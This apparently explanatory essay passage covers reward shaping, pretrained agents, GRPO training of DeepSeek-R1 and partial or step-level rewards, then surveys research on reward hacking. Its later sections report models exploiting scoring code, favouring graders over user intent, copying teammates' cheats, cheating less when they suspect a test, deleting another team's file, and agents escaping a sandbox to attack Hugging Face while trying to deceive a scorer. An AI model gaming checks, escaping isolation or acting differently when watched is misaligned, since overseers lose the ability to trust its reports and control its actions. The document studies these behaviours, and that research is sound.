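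For an agent trained from scratch with a shaped reward, the most practical of these remedies is often to keep measuring success on the original task, and to revise or phase out the shaping rewards when the shaped return rises but the success rate doesn't. This doesn't need a reference policy or a list of exploits. It works poorly early in training, because an agent still learning the first stage of the task and an agent that has settled into repeating the same rewarded actions can both have a rising shaped return and a success rate of zero.

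## Agents that start from a pretrained model

An agent that starts with random parameters can have a success rate of zero on the original task for most of training, and the designer learns little from the success rate during that time. A *pretrained* agent has learned from other data, such as recordings of people or large amounts of text, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may occasionally complete the task from the start. If partial rewards are needed because agents start with random parameters, a pretrained agent should need fewer of them.

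### What a better first guess is worth

A randomly acting agent gets each choice on the 20-choice lock right with probability 0.5, so it opens the lock about once in a million episodes. If pretraining raises that probability to 0.9, the agent opens the lock in 12% of episodes, which is often enough to learn from the final reward alone.

| Chance of getting each choice right | 20 in a row | 200 in a row |
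|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 4 × 10⁷⁹ |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.9 | 12% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |

Even with pretraining, an agent's chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the number of choices it must get right. An agent that is right 90% of the time is practically certain to fail a task that requires 200 correct choices, so better pretraining mostly lets designers set longer tasks before failure becomes almost certain. The first row shows that an agent with misleading knowledge does worse than one with none.

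A pretrained agent can also do well on average but almost always fail at one choice. If it has a 0.9 chance of choosing correctly on 19 of the 20 choices and a 0.001 chance on the other, it opens the lock about once in 7,400 episodes. The designer then needs to help with only that one choice, which is much less work than dividing the whole task into stages.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether their theory could predict the benefit of a pretrained start. In 82 of their 155 tasks, they started PPO from a policy that had learned from human play or from a similar task. To calculate the new effective horizon, they let the pretrained policy finish each trial episode instead of a random policy. On the lock, for example, an agent with a 0.9 chance of making each choice correctly would succeed 13.5% of the time after a correct first choice and never after a wrong one. Detecting that difference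 would take a few dozen episodes, compared with around half a million for a random policy.

The paper reports that the effective horizon accurately predicted how pretraining changed the number of training steps. Three of the older bounds do not depend on the starting policy, so they predict no change. A fourth, based on how long the policy takes to try every action in every state, was very inaccurate. The paper also describes the effective horizon's predictions for reward shaping as accurate, though they were much weaker, so "accurately" may be generous here too. The experiment did not test whether pretraining can replace shaping, because it never compared the two on the same task.

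AlphaStar was an early large example of an agent that started from a pretrained model. It learned to imitate human games before it trained with reinforcement learning. Language models are now the most important example.

### Rewarding a language model for the right answer

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Suppose the model can choose from 100,000 tokens and a solution to a mathematics problem takes 1,000 of them. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, so an agent with random parameters would never write a correct solution. A model that has learned to predict human writing may solve the problem in one attempt in ten.

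*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The first of these models, R1-Zero, learned from two rewards that a program calculated by fixed rules. For the accuracy reward, the program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases. An attempt received 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections.

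Despite its name, R1-Zero didn't start from zero. DeepSeek built it on a pretrained model and left out only the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Training used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.
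4. It makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

If 2 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, ignoring the format reward. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 12% of the time will have at least one success in 87% of groups, compared with about one group in 65,000 for a model that solves it once in a million attempts.

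Each token in an attempt gets the same credit, even those in a bad step that the model later corrected. AlphaZero's training has the same flaw. In both cases, the errors tend to average out over many attempts.

The format reward is an added term that a model can earn without solving anything. But it is fairly safe, because the model can't collect it repeatedly in one answer. It also gives the model no reason to avoid being correct, since a correct answer in the right format earns both rewards.

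DeepSeek's researchers decided against using another neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers or the steps of its reasoning, because they were concerned that the model would learn to exploit the judge and that training a judge would take more resources. A judge trained on examples will be wrong about some outputs, and a model trained for long on its scores will tend to find those outputs. A program that compares a numerical answer with the correct one makes fewer mistakes, but it works only for tasks with a checkable answer.

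R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, because its reward addressed neither problem. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that DeepSeek used neural networks that predict human preferences only in the last stage, after the model's reasoning was well established. Like the penalties for straining a robot's motors, most of these additions were meant to give the finished model qualities its designers wanted, not to help it find its first correct answer.

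### When every attempt fails

A pretrained model facing a hard enough problem is in much the same position as an untrained one. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such problems as those on which almost all of a model's attempts fail. Rewards for correct answers are too rare to learn from, and penalising wrong answers can make the model worse. Training the model to imitate worked solutions is also difficult, because there are few of them and their reasoning is complex. The paper's method trains the model on expert solutions one step at a time, which reintroduces the designer's knowledge through demonstrations.

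*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a partial reward to train models that write programs. These models normally earn a reward only when a program passes every test. On some tasks, the starting model never wrote such a program. All its attempts earned zero, so GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, had nothing to learn from. The researchers then trained the model in two phases. In the first, the reward was the fraction of tests passed, and the share of programs that passed every test rose above zero but stayed below 1%. In the second, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward.

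A small success rate is enough for GRPO to start learning. If 0.5% of programs pass every test, about one in 13 groups of 16 programs contains a success.

The researchers found that the partial reward worked as a warm-up but couldn't replace the full one. It could mislead an agent if, for example, a program has to answer yes or no and the right answer is no in seven of the ten tests. A program that always prints "no" earns 0.7, while a serious attempt with a bug might earn 0.4. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both earn 0. Switching to the full reward partway through training is like phasing out a hint, and it has the same timing problem.

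The need for partial rewards depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. Its success rate can be near zero because its parameters are random or because the task requires knowledge the model lacks.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A designer could also reward a model for every correct step in a solution. Suppose a judge gives 0.1 for each correct line and 1 for the right answer. Ten true but useless lines, such as restatements of the problem, would then earn as much as the answer. A model could keep adding them indefinitely, like the soccer robot that kept touching the ball.

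Averaging the judge's scores over all the lines would stop the total from growing, but the model could still hide mistakes. A solution with one wrong line out of two scores 0.5. If the model adds eight harmless lines, the score rises to 0.9.

A better rule rewards each line for the change it makes in the model's chance of reaching the right answer:

| What the model writes | Chance of success afterwards | Reward |
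|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | |
| A useful step | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A restatement of the problem | 0.7 | 0 |
| A mistake | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| A correction | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The right answer | 1 | 0.3 |

Padding now earns nothing, and making a mistake and then correcting it earns nothing overall. This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential, so the total reward is the final value minus the starting one, here 0.6. If the rule ignored decreases, as the bicycle's reward did, the model could earn 0.5 each time it made a mistake and fixed it.

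One way to estimate the chance of success is to have the model finish the solution many times from each line and count how often it is right. With 32 completions per line, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, and a 20-line solution needs 640 completions. A neural network trained to predict the chance would use less compute, but the model might learn to write lines for which the network predicts too high a chance.

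Setting the last value in the table by checking the answer gives some protection against this. Errors in the intermediate values then cancel out, so the model can't raise its total reward by writing lines that the network overrates. This holds only if the training algorithm credits each line with all the rewards that follow it. An algorithm that credited each line with only its own reward would teach the model to write such lines.

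### Giving the agent its goal in words

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that *language agents* could avoid these problems. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action. In their main example, from a study by Park and colleagues, each character in a simulated town had a backstory and goals written as text. The program recorded what each character observed, selected the important memories and used the language model to write a plan for the next day.

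Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that shaping fails because an agent trained on reward alone can't tell which rewards represent the goal and which are only hints. The CoastRunners boat, for example, had no reason to prefer finishing the race to hitting targets. A language agent is given its goal in words, and its language model was trained on a great deal of text about races, so it can infer that targets are a means to an end. The designer can ask it to win the race without adding partial rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this a systematic solution to misspecified rewards, and consider it one of several reasons to cut estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by about a factor of ten.

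The argument is right that people now give AI agents complicated tasks in a sentence or two, and that the agents usually understand the instructions. Nobody has to write a reward function for each new task.

However, the language model inside the agent is itself trained with rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that models trained on human approval sometimes change their answers to suit the user. The problem grew when developers began to train models on long tasks with automatic checks. Developers then specify the goal twice, once in the instructions and once in the check. When the two differ, training reinforces whatever behavior passes the check.

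### What happened when the instructions and the test disagreed

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models from several developers had exploited faults in its scoring code or interfered with the task's setup to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked, the models disavowed this behaviour and showed that they knew users didn't want it, so lack of understanding doesn't explain it.

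METR also tried telling a model not to do it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts that involved reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

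The differences between the rows could be partly chance, but no instruction brought the rate below 70%. Stating the goal in plain words was not enough to stop this model from using the exploit, even when the instruction ruled it out.

Training seems to be part of why these models exploit rewards. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research told the model o3 what users and developers preferred and what the grading program would reward, then tested which it followed when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as reinforcement learning went on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models never took one. Rogero reports that models with more reinforcement learning tended to exploit the tasks at higher rates there, and that 72% of the exploits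 came with an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. The models often described this as legitimate problem-solving. Models that avoided shortcuts on standard tasks could start taking them on harder versions.

Models that differ in their training also differ in other ways, so the association doesn't prove causation. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence because it followed one model through training.

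Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, took a set of small grid tasks designed to reveal unsafe behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning agents and rewrote them as text. Language models of various sizes exploited the text versions as well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may still be right that words can do something reward functions can't. Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit their rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero describes a method called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable. This made the deception and sabotage far less common, perhaps because the model was no longer learning to disobey. So the wording of a task can affect what a model learns from the same reward. Nobody understands well why the method works,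 and later research has found gaps in it.

### Knowing how to find an exploit

Pretraining makes exploits easier to find for the same reason it makes solutions easier to find. Opryshko and colleagues' robot arm was unlikely to find a hidden button through random movements, but a language model that can read the scoring program may not need to search.

Language models can also learn exploits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on shared problems and could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled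 as rejected.

The effect carried over to new problems. When agents had no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of those that had previously seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. These agents picked up a bad habit by reading, whereas the agents on the grid in the first section could do so only by collecting the reward for it.

Capable agents can also exploit rewards in much more serious ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

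The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit their rewards more often. Rogero compares three studies of coding agents. In two, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one study and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less. Developers may be training newer models specifically not to cheat, which would hide any effect of capability.

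### Rates at the end of 2026

The newest models do cheat less on at least one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal gives further results from the same test, and the table combines the two:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
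|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Small differences are less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior that isn't reward hacking in the narrow sense. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is a bad way to reach the goal but doesn't necessarily involve fooling a scorer.

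METR's 80% and Gray Swan's 0.8% can't be read as a hundredfold improvement, because the tasks are different. Rates for the same model also vary widely between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same score.

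In the same post, peralice reports that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in one test environment. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model behaves better when it has reason to think someone is testing it, a low cheating rate in a test may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

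OpenAI looked at ordinary use more directly, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. OpenAI says the better behaviour came from improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so its developers were still improving the reward even for a model that starts with this much knowledge.
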